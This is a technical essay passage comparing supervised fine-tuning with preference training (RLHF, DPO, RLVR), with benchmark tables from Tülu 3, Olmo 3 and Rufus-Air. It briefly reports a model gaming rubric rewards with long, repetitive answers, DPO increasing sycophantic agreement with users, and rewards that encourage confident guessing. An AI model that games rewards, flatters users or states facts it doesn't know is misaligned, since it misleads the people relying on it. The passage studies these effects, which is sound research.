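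A researcher who wants a professionally trained baseline can use a released chat model. When Meta published Llama 2 in 2023, for instance, it released a base version and a chat version at each size, so anyone could apply a prompt or a small dataset to the base version and compare the result with Meta's chat model. This design is popular with good reason, because pretraining is the same on both sides, the baseline is free, and the comparison helps answer whether a user could do without the developer's tuning. But the chat model is the product of SFT, preference data, safety training and many unpublished choices together. If the cheaper method loses, the cause could be the developer's better SFT data rather than its use of preferences. If it wins on helpfulness, the reason may be that the developer trained the chat model to refuse more requests.

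Such comparisons can settle little, and OpenAI's own models are an example. In 2023, outsiders learned that text-davinci-003 was the only model in OpenAI's publicly available instruct series trained with PPO. Dubois and colleagues report that some people then began to doubt that reinforcement learning mattered much, since text-davinci-002 already worked very well without it. But so little had been published about either model that outsiders could not tell what else had changed between them.

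The loosest claim rests on a benchmark that uses an RLHF model as a fixed opponent, usually for models built on a different base model. Dubois and colleagues chose text-davinci-003 because it was about as good as the models they were training and because other researchers knew it well. A benchmark separates models best when they are evenly matched with the opponent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an improvement that lifts a win rate from 50% to 55% would lift one of 90% only to about 92%. ChatGPT's win rate against text-davinci-003 was 89%, so that opponent was already too weak for the best models of 2023. AlpacaEval began with text-davinci-003 and the same 805 instructions, then changed the opponent to GPT-4 Turbo in its second version in 2024. Arena-Hard, a 2024 benchmark of 500 difficult user requests, used an early version of GPT-4 as its opponent.

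Low prices explain much of their success. AlpacaFarm paid human annotators $242 to evaluate a single model on its 805 instructions. Its simulated judges cost about $12 per thousand comparisons, against $300 for people. They agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. A small group could test a new idea in an afternoon and list it beside the best-known commercial models. LIMA, a 2023 model tuned on only 1,000 examples, got much of its attention from comparisons with text-davinci-003 and other commercial assistants. Such comparisons can show that people or an LLM judge like a model's answers to these particular requests, but not how much of that is due to the tuning, because LIMA's base model, with 65 billion parameters, was not the one OpenAI had used.

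## What does preference training add in the pipelines of 2025 and 2026?

The pipeline of 2022 ended with PPO against a reward model. Most open pipelines since late 2024 also include a second kind of reinforcement learning, in which an automatic check sets the reward. For example, a program compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its models went through SFT, then DPO on preference pairs, then RLVR. The Allen Institute for AI, which produced Tülu 3, kept that order for its later models OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.

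Other developers arrange the stages differently. The open Swiss model Apertus 1.5 8B went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage, in that order, according to *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how training stages change a model. Zyphra's ZAYA1-8B had SFT and then four stages of reinforcement learning. The first three used almost entirely checkable reasoning problems, and the last was for general chat and style, according to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026). Developers commonly leave out preference training for models meant for reasoning or agent work, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining.

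A cheap method that "comes close to RLHF" today therefore performs almost as well as a model trained in several stages, only some of which use preferences. A few open projects publish scores after each stage, so readers can estimate what the preferences contributed.

### How a check enters the objective

RLVR keeps the objective of RLHF and replaces the reward model's score with the result of the check, $v(x,y)$:

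$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,v(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right], \qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ passes}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The optimum has the same form as before. It multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so those answers keep their relative proportions from the reference model. It therefore doesn't favor a patient explanation over a curt solution that reaches the same number.

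Developers often drop the KL penalty. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so to let the model move further from the reference model, and reports no resulting instability or over-optimisation. With $\beta = 0$, every model that always passes maximises the objective, whatever its style, so nothing in the objective keeps the style close to the reference model's.

Most of these pipelines use a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces PPO's value function with a simple average. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean:

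$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

If 4 of 16 answers pass, the mean is 0.25. Each passing answer gets an advantage of +0.75, and training makes its tokens more likely, while each failing answer gets −0.25. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to training. Developers therefore filter prompts by difficulty. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed every prompt that the model already solved more than 62.5% of the time. Writing the answers takes most of the compute, about 5 times as much as the weight updates for their 32-billion-parameter model and 14 times for the smaller one.

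### Tülu 3: most of the chat gain comes from preferences

Lambert and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and used about 939,000 prompts for SFT. For DPO, they collected answers from the SFT model and other models, had an LLM judge compare them, and kept about 354,000 pairs. They then used RLVR to train on maths problems and instructions that a program can check.

The table gives scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. AlpacaEval 2 measures chat quality as a win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for response length. IFEval has about 500 prompts with exact requirements, such as a word limit. MATH contains competition problems, and GSM8K contains grade-school math problems. The safety score is the average of six tests.

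| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
| IFEval | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| Safety | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |

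On AlpacaEval, DPO added between 19 and 23 points at every size, over 90% of the total gain after SFT. At all three sizes, the SFT models scored below Meta's own chat versions of the same base models (24.2, 33.4 and 38.5), and the DPO models scored above them. But one LLM judge chose the training pairs and another scored the test, so part of the gain may come from a better fit to preferences that LLM judges share.

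Maths scores also improved at the preference stage, at least in the two smaller models. DPO raised MATH scores by 10.5 points at 8B and 8.6 at 70B, while RLVR, which trained on maths directly, added less than 2 points to either. At 405B, however, DPO lowered the score by 3.5 points and RLVR raised it by 7.4. The 70B model averaged 76.2 over the full set of tests both before and after RLVR. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports more consistent benefits from RLVR in the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2.

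Truthfulness improved after SFT, as it had for InstructGPT. DPO raised the 8B model's TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 56.1 and the 70B model's from 55.7 to 67.9. Both scores then fell slightly with RLVR.

Safety scores fell after SFT at every model size, by about 6 to 8 points in the smaller models. A shortage of safety data doesn't obviously explain the drop, since safety prompts made up about 15% of the DPO pool and 12% of the SFT prompts. The judge may have favoured fuller answers in borderline cases, but the scores alone don't show whether it did.

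### Olmo 3: longer reinforcement learning undoes a preference gain

Olmo 3 Think writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data, about 2.3 million examples, came largely from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For DPO, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer to each of 200,000 prompts from Qwen3 32B, a fairly strong model, and the rejected answer from Qwen3 0.6B, a very weak one. They used no judge to check which answer in each pair was better. The method, called delta learning, relies on the stronger model's answers being better on average.

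The reinforcement learning stage also mixes different kinds of prompts. About a fifth of its roughly 105,000 prompts are general chat, for which an LLM judge gives a score between 0 and 1. The rest are maths, code and exact instructions with automatic checks. The 32B model first trained for 750 steps at this stage. The developers later continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

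| Test | 7B SFT | 7B DPO | 7B RL | 32B SFT | 32B DPO | 32B RL, 750 steps | 32B RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
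| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO again improved chat, by 6.7 points at 7B and 9.5 at 32B, but it lowered scores on IFEval, which tests exact instruction following, by 2.0 and 3.3 points. Both drops are larger than the test's usual spread between repeated runs, which Ettinger and colleagues put at 0.9. Reinforcement learning then raised IFEval scores by more than DPO had lowered them. Some of that gain comes from training on prompts with the same types of constraint, but scores rose even more on IFBench, which tests types that IFEval lacks.

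The 32B model's AlpacaEval score fell by 4.4 points in the first 750 steps and by another 5.1 in the longer run, ending at 69.1, the same as after SFT. The model may have lost the qualities DPO had added because there was no KL penalty and four-fifths of the prompts rewarded only a correct result. This is a conjecture, since no score is reported for an equally long run with the penalty. At 7B, chat improved slightly during reinforcement learning.

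The increase in the safety score from 68.8 to 83.6 is harder to explain, because the reinforcement learning data had no safety category. If only safety data or preference pairs could improve safety, the score should not have changed.

Standard tests can also miss harm done by preference training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B went along with the user when it should not have. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. Training on delta-learning pairs alone produced more of this behaviour than training on pairs chosen by a GPT judge, although neither kind of data was about agreeing with users.

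The tables show the change that followed each stage, which is not quite the same as the change the stage caused. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) makes this point about single sequences of stages and compares five: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or by GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. Ettinger and colleagues have direct evidence that the order matters, because their reinforcement learning gained more when it started from the DPO model than from the SFT model. So some of the gains in the column after DPO are partly due to DPO, and a pipeline without it might lose more than the DPO column suggests.

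### Rubric rewards and what automatic checks miss

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, eight-stage pipeline that a team at Amazon applied to GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The team ordered the stages mainly by how easily a model could exploit the reward. Maths and code come first because their checks are hard to exploit, and a preference stage that the team calls RLHF comes last.

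The fourth stage trains instruction following with rubrics. A rubric here is a condition that the answer must meet, and the reward is 1 only if the answer meets all of them:

$$R(x,y) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} c_k(x,y), \qquad c_k(x,y)\in\{0,1\}$$

$R$ replaces $v$ in the objective, and $c_k$ records whether the answer meets the $k$-th condition. A Python function checks the mechanical conditions, such as the number of paragraphs. An LLM judge checks the others, such as whether a menu avoids shellfish after the user mentioned an allergy several turns earlier. An answer that meets two of three conditions gets no reward, the same as one that meets none.

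Chang and colleagues included only necessary conditions in their rubrics. When they added desirable extras, about ten conditions per prompt, the model began to write long, repetitive answers to cover as many as it could. With a rubric, the judge answers a series of yes-or-no questions instead of deciding which answer is better, but someone still has to choose the questions that matter.

When judges give partial credit, the original form of GRPO can also exaggerate small differences in score, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of 16, one answer that beats 15 equal ones gets an advantage of 3.75, whether it leads by a full point or by a tenth of a point that may be judging noise. Chang and colleagues dropped the division in the stage that trained web search, and the pass rate on held-out questions was higher in every comparison.

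The table lists some of the stages, their rewards, and the scores just before and after each stage. GPQA tests expert-level science, and Multi-challenge tests conversations over several turns. Arena-Hard v2 gives the model's win rate against an early GPT-4, as judged by an LLM.

| Stage | Source of the reward | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning RL | answer check | GPQA | 68.2 | 73.5 |
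| Reasoning RL | answer check | AIME 2025 | 90.8 | 88.0 |
| Instruction-following RL | rubrics | IFEval | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Instruction-following RL | rubrics | IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| Instruction-following RL | rubrics | Multi-challenge | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| RLHF | reward model | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| RLHF | reward model | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the drop of 2.8 points is less than one problem. The last stage, RLHF, had a larger effect on creative writing. It raised the model's win rate by 14.4 points, from 38.6% after SFT and six stages of reinforcement learning to 53%. Z.ai's own chat model still did better, at 60.3%, although the new model beat it on every other test in the paper. Nobody measured creative writing at the earlier stages, so the low score before RLHF could come from the SFT data as well as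 from the reinforcement learning.

No program can tell whether a story is good, or judge much else that people want from an assistant, such as a suitable tone, an explanation pitched at the right level, and sound judgement about when to refuse. Chang and colleagues say they added RLHF as the last stage because answers had grown longer over the earlier stages without becoming proportionately more useful, and because none of those stages had explicitly checked the final answer for harmful or incoherent content. Their tests did not cover safety, so it remains unknown whether RLHF made the answers safer.

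An openly available reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the answers, so this form of RLHF involved no new human judgements. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, the dataset that Anthropic's crowdworkers had produced for its 2022 assistant, but the team did not use the workers' choices between answers. HelpSteer3, a more varied collection, was too hard for the reward model to score reliably, and training on its prompts made the language model worse at scientific reasoning and instruction following. Prompts with complex constraints failed for a similar reason. With the final prompt set, scores for the other abilities the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

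The first stage, SFT, produced a strong model but took a lot of compute for a baseline. After SFT alone, the Amazon model beat Z.ai's chat model, which had been through reinforcement learning, on IFEval (88.3 to 83.0), IFBench (57.8 to 33.6) and AIME 2025 (90.8 to 84.2). Of the five tests compared, it lost only on GPQA. But this SFT used 9 million examples, many of them written by models that had been trained with reinforcement learning. It ran for about 13 days on 512 processors and used more compute than any other stage that the team could account for, whereas InstructGPT's SFT had used little compute compared with its later training.

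### What developers say about preferences

Developers disagree about what preference data is for. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the software company JetBrains, explains that the team chose RLVR over RLHF because every training prompt had an unambiguous check. This let them avoid using a reward model, whose errors might have outweighed the useful signal. That reasoning holds for code and maths, but it is of little help in deciding how to train an assistant that must also respond to complaints or write poems.

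*What Broke & Why* similarly argues that preference training shapes taste well and correctness poorly. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes preference training as re-ranking behaviours that SFT has already made available. Ettinger and colleagues go further and treat DPO as a way to improve reasoning, which the scores support in part. DPO raised Olmo 3's results on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by 7.3 points at 7B and 6.1 at 32B, and Tülu 3's smaller models gained more in maths from DPO than from RLVR. The disagreement may stem from differences in the preference pairs. A pair that contrasts a strong model's solution with a weak model's contains information about correctness, whereas a pair of equally correct answers can only train taste.

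All of this evidence comes from developers who chose to publish their methods. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers, had released its post-training data. Almost two years later, Chang and colleagues complain that published recipes still leave out the details another team would need most. Even in a fairly open report, the developers of ZAYA1-8B name the kinds of data in their SFT mixture but not the individual datasets. It is therefore only a reasonable assumption that preferences do for the leading commercial assistants what they did for Tülu 3 or Rufus-Air. We can't infer the size of the effect in those assistants from open models, because the commercial assistants may have much better preference data and much longer training in their other stages.

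### What "matches RLHF" can mean now

A claim to match a modern pipeline needs a separate result for each kind of behaviour, since an average or a single chat score can hide large differences in both directions. The SFT version of Olmo 3 Think 32B and the final version, Olmo 3.1, both score 69.1 on AlpacaEval, but they are 31 points apart on IFBench, 19 on safety and 12 on AIME 2025. A researcher who compared them on AlpacaEval alone could wrongly conclude that supervised tuning matches the full pipeline. The pattern is reversed for Tülu 3 70B, whose SFT and final versions differ by 23.5 points on AlpacaEval but only 1.1 on IFEval.

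The released chat model used as a reference can also change while its name stays almost the same, so a tie with it applies only to the version tested. The 32B reasoning model in Olmo 3.1 scored 5 points lower on AlpacaEval and 20 points higher on IFBench than the one in Olmo 3, with the same base model and the same reinforcement learning data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes RLHF in commercial products as a continuing process in which developers revise the preference data, safety policies and reward models.

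A newer model trained only with SFT can outscore an older one that also had preference training. OLMo 2 32B, trained with SFT, DPO and RLVR, scores 38.0 on AlpacaEval and 49.2 on MATH. The SFT-only version of Olmo 3 Think scores 69.1 and 95.6, though it is slightly behind on IFEval. The newer model has a better base and learned to reason at length from stronger models, so the comparison can't establish whether SFT has caught up with preference training. But "as good as an RLHF model" is an easy standard to meet if the RLHF model is a year or two old.

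The useful reference for measuring what preferences contribute is the checkpoint directly after the preference stage, with the checkpoint directly before it as the baseline. A cheaper method applied to the same SFT model can then be compared with both. On Tülu 3 8B, the preference stage raises the AlpacaEval score from 12.4 to 33.5 and lowers the safety score from 93.1 to 87.2. If the reference is the finished model instead, a cheaper method that falls short in maths may be missing the later training with verifiable rewards, and adding preference data might not close the gap.

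## Why might learning from comparisons beat copying good answers?

In AlpacaFarm, PPO raised the SFT model's human win rate from 44% to 55%, while further SFT on the winning answer from each pair lowered it to 38%. Both methods used the same comparisons, so the comparisons must have contained useful information that the winning answers alone lacked. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be true. Under each explanation, copying good answers should be enough for a different set of tasks.

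### Judging can be easier than writing

SFT trains a model to reproduce the answers in its data, including the mediocre ones, so at best it should write about as well as the people who supplied them. Learning from a judge's comparisons can make it better than that. Suppose a model imitates its writers perfectly, and a reliable judge picks the better of two of its answers. The chosen answer will beat a new one from the writers two-thirds of the time, because each of the three is equally likely to be the best and two came from the model. If the judge picks from four answers, the chosen one will win 80% of the time. Training the model towards the judge's choices makes answers like these its normal output.

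AlpacaFarm gives some evidence that this happens. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, note that its SFT model was trained on answers by text-davinci-003, the same model it was compared against in the evaluation. A perfect copy of text-davinci-003 would have won 50% of the time. The SFT model won less often than that and the PPO model won more often, though PPO's longer answers may account for part of its lead.

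Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested when comparisons help. They used Anthropic language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and data that paired a better text with a worse one. They trained one copy of each model on only the better texts, with the SFT loss, and another on both texts, with the reward-model loss. They measured how well each copy picked out the better text in new pairs, scoring each text for the SFT copy by the average log-probability per token that the copy gave it.

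Reward models did much better than SFT on three tasks where quality is a matter of degree: judging summaries, choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, and saying which of two situations is more pleasant. Their lead tended to grow with model size. On six tasks with right and wrong answers, the two methods were about equal. For one of these, Askell and colleagues collected about 500,000 Python functions, had their models write new versions, and tested which ones worked. SFT and reward models were about equally good at picking working code out of 100 attempts.

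One explanation is that when quality varies by degree, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) must either use only the very best texts, which leaves little data, or copy many mediocre ones. The better of two poor summaries is still a poor example to copy, but a function that passes its tests is a good example whatever it was compared with.

This experiment measured how well models recognise good answers, whereas SFT is meant to teach them to write good answers. The equal result on code may also be partly due to the models' earlier training, which included a lot of Python. Askell and colleagues suggest this is one reason a study of maths problems, with far less data, found more benefit from learning to tell right from wrong.

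### A detour that adds no information

It is still surprising that a separate reward model should help. It learns only from the comparisons, and the answers that the language model writes during reinforcement learning add no new human judgements, because the reward model scores them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that going through a reward model can lose information but can't add any. In principle, training the language model directly on the comparisons should therefore work at least as well.

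They prove that under ideal conditions the two routes lead to the same model. Solved for the reward, the formula for the best RLHF policy becomes

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one answer's score from another's. Each policy therefore corresponds to a reward that predicts the same choices, and the reward that best fits the comparisons corresponds to the policy that best fits them. If the reward model and the language model can represent the same functions, and training finds the exact optimum, reinforcement learning produces the same policy as training directly on the comparisons.

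In practice, training a reward model first helped. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, on the Reddit summaries. They trained some with DPO directly on the human comparisons. For the others, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, used it to rank the models' own summaries, and then ran DPO on those rankings. The second group's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, as judged by GPT-4o.

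Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a generation–verification gap, which means that a good answer is easier to check than to produce. A route through a maze, for instance, is good if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and a few examples are enough to learn that short rule. Learning to walk the maze takes many more examples, because it requires knowing the right turn at every junction. If the same holds for summaries, a reward model can learn the simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning can then find the complicated behaviour that satisfies it.

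Some of their results support this. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked summaries almost as well as one of equal size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. The researchers also tested whether the advantage would disappear when judging was no easier than writing. When they limited summaries to two words, the reward model added about 1 point. When they replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a version of the ROUGE metric, the reward model added nothing. Scoring by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference summary, and a model that knows it could write it out.

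These were good tests because the explanation could have failed them. But they cover only one task, use a language model as the judge, and compare two kinds of preference training with each other, not with SFT. How much easier it is to check an answer than to write one also depends on who does the checking. Running code is an easy way to find out whether it works, but Askell and colleagues' reward models had to predict the result from reading the code, which may be nearly as hard as writing it.

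### Learning what not to write

SFT trains the model only on good answers. Because probabilities add up to 1, making one answer more likely must make some others less likely, but these need not be the bad ones. A bad answer often resembles a good one in length, tone and wording, so training on the good one can make both more likely.

Suppose the reference model gives a right, detailed answer 10% of the time, a detailed answer with a serious error 10% of the time, and a vague one-line answer 80% of the time. A round of SFT on the right answer multiplies its weight by 8. Because the wrong answer is so similar, its weight also rises, by a factor of 5. Training on a comparison between the two then triples the weight of the right answer and divides that of the wrong one by 3. After dividing by the total, the probabilities are:

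| | Right, detailed | Wrong, detailed | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| After one round of SFT | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| After two rounds of SFT | 66% | 26% | 8% |
| After one round of SFT, then the comparison | 71% | 5% | 24% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the right answer much more common, but it also makes the wrong answer more than twice as common, and a second round of fine-tuning doesn't reduce it. Training on comparisons does reduce it, because the features the two answers share cancel out and training has to act on their differences.

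The factors are invented, but Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) observed the same effect in real models in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. When they fine-tuned on the preferred answers alone, the rejected answers became more likely too. DPO, which lowers the probability of the rejected answer relative to the preferred one, improved the average reward far more than this kind of SFT. This held both with AlpacaFarm's data and with UltraFeedback, a collection of answers from several strong models. Separate reward models scored the answers, so the result doesn't show directly that people would have agreed.

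Training against rejected answers can also make the preferred ones less likely, as DPO did in a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on AlpacaFarm's data. The gap between preferred and rejected answers widened, but both lost probability to other answers that nobody had compared. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, preferred answers became more likely and rejected ones less likely, as intended. Tajwar and colleagues think it helped that the model was larger and that the paired answers differed more in content.

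### Practice on the model's own answers

During SFT, the model predicts each token after text someone else wrote. In use, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. If it makes a mistake on 1% of tokens, a 100-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and the SFT data may have no examples of how to continue after it. On-policy training scores answers the model wrote itself, so the training includes its typical errors.

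Swamy and colleagues doubt that this explains much, since a language model can't delete a token and try again. The objection is weaker for models that reason at length, because they can correct an error later in their reasoning.

Tajwar and colleagues tested on-policy training, in which a model learns from samples it has just generated. In one experiment they rewarded very short answers, which the reference model seldom wrote, and PPO did better the more often they refreshed its training samples. When they rewarded answers of average length, which were already common, fresh samples made little difference. On-policy data therefore seems to help most when training has to move the model far from where it began.

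They link this result to negative examples by distinguishing "mode-covering" from "mode-seeking" training. Suppose a model must name a large American city in two words, choosing each word without regard to the other. Half of its training examples are "New York" and half are "Los Angeles". The SFT loss is lowest, averaging 1.39, when the model gives every word a probability of 50%, but then half of its answers are "New Angeles" or "Los York". If it chose "New" and "York" 95% of the time each, about 90% of its answers would be real cities, but the SFT loss would rise to 3.05 because "Los Angeles" had become so unlikely. SFT is mode-covering because it favours giving weight to both cities even when that produces nonsense, whereas a reward for naming a real city favours settling on one. Actual language models take earlier words into account, but they can't learn every dependence in a long answer.

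The largest differences between SFT and reinforcement learning come from tasks with verifiable rewards. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that takes text and images, on two tasks and then tested it under different rules. In the first task, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, it navigated city streets using compass directions in training and "left" or "right" in the test. Each task had a text version and an image version. The table gives scores under the unfamiliar rules.

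| Task | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The card scores are the share of games solved, and the navigation scores are the share of correct steps. In the text version of navigation, the model lost almost all of an ability it had before SFT, probably because SFT taught it to answer with compass directions whatever the prompt asked for.

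This is strong evidence against SFT on a narrow dataset with a single rule, but much weaker evidence about SFT on the broad mixtures used for assistants. The reinforcement learning runs let the model revise its answer after feedback from an automatic checker, and they started from a model that had already had some SFT, which kept its output in a usable format. The experiments used no human preferences. Other work reports smaller differences. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, notes that SFT on a stronger model's answers can match or beat reinforcement learning in some settings, and it proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the remaining gap.

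On-policy training may also damage existing abilities less. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) examines why online reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. One plausible reason is that it strengthens answers the model already gives, whereas SFT can pull the model towards text it would not have written.

### Knowing when to say "I don't know"

John Schulman, who led the development of PPO at OpenAI, has suggested that copying good answers can teach a model to state facts it doesn't know. An SFT example that gives a minor poet's birth date teaches the model to answer such questions if it knows the date, but to guess if it doesn't. An example that says "I don't know" teaches the model to withhold the date if it does know it. The person who writes the examples can't tell whether the model knows the date.

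A reward can depend on whether the model's own answer is right. Let a correct answer earn 1, an admission of ignorance 0, and a wrong answer $-c$. If the model is right with probability $p$, guessing is worthwhile when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 1$, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with $c = 3$, when it is more than 75% sure. If the model has some internal signal of how sure it is, training can teach it to use that signal.

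To discourage guessing, the reward has to penalise errors more than abstention. The usual verifiable reward gives 0 for both, so the extra penalty for an error is $c = 0$ and guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Human comparisons have a similar weakness when labellers can't check the facts, since they may well prefer a confidently stated date to an admission of not knowing.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. InstructGPT's large lead over SFT on TruthfulQA doesn't support it, because that score gives no credit for abstaining, so the lead must come from something else. SFT could also teach abstention if developers first asked the model each question and wrote "I don't know" as the example answer wherever it was wrong. This would require the model's own answers, but not preferences or reinforcement learning.

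### Unfamiliar prompts and less varied answers

Kirk and colleagues tested whether RLHF's advantage carries over to prompts unlike those in training. They compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-16 on LLaMA 7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. They trained summarisation models on Reddit posts and tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. For instruction following, they used AlpacaFarm's models and three sets of prompts: new prompts of the same kind as those in training, the more varied AlpacaEval set, and a harder set in which each prompt asked for several steps.

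RLHF beat SFT on every set, but it was already ahead on familiar prompts, so the researchers tested generalisation by measuring how far each model's win rate fell as the prompts changed. The fall was about the same for both models on news articles and on AlpacaEval, although RLHF's win rate in direct comparisons with SFT rose by about 3.5 points on AlpacaEval. The multi-step instructions were the only set where RLHF held up much better. This could be important for assistants, whose users send unexpected requests, but the evidence comes from a single test set.

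Theory does not yet explain the advantage. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a simplified reward model and suitable data, RLHF's generalisation error is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training samples. Supervised learning has standard guarantees of the same form, so the proof gives no reason to expect RLHF to do better.

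RLHF also made the output less varied. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much they differed in wording and meaning. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's, and its summaries of different posts were slightly more alike. Best-of-16 did not make summaries of different posts more alike, so the reward model alone can't be the cause. A third measure, based on whether the summaries contradicted one another, showed no clear difference. On instruction following, the researchers found no meaningful change, but their measures suited short texts better than long answers.

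Some loss of variety follows from the RLHF objective. At its optimum, a difference of $d$ in reward multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{d/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Kirk and colleagues used, a difference of 0.2 turns even odds into 55 to 1. A larger $\beta$ should therefore restore variety, but when they raised it, the summaries became worse and even less varied, so the formula can't be the whole explanation. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also reports that SFT and reward-based training affect variety differently, depending on whether one measures it in next-token probabilities or in finished texts.

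### When supervised tuning should do as well

SFT has the best chance of matching methods that learn from comparisons when the model already tends to give the answers people want. In Tajwar and colleagues' experiments with average-length answers, SFT on the preferred answers did about as well as DPO. They see the same pattern in a study by Sharma and colleagues, where one AI model both wrote the training answers and judged the results. SFT had already moved the model close to the answers the judge rated highly, which left little for other methods to improve.

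The benefit of comparisons also depends on who wrote the examples. Learning to do better than a hurried Reddit user is valuable, but learning to do better than a far stronger model is much less so when the student can't yet match its answers. A developer with access to such a model may get more from copying it than from comparing the student's own attempts. Swamy and colleagues' explanation implies that the advantage of a reward model should disappear with unlimited data, but in their experiments it stayed about the same as they added more comparisons.

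SFT should therefore be enough for a tool that extracts dates from contracts, where answers are short, right or wrong, and similar from one day to the next. It may even be better for writing stories or generating test attacks on other models, where Kirk and colleagues recommend it because variety matters more. A general assistant is much harder for SFT because its answers are long, their quality is a matter of degree, and users keep sending requests that no one wrote an example for.

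## How far does supervised tuning go without preference data?

The best-known result in favour of SFT comes from a general assistant, which ought to be the hardest case for it. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 examples, without a reward model, preference pairs or reinforcement learning. People often liked the model's answers as much as those of commercial assistants.

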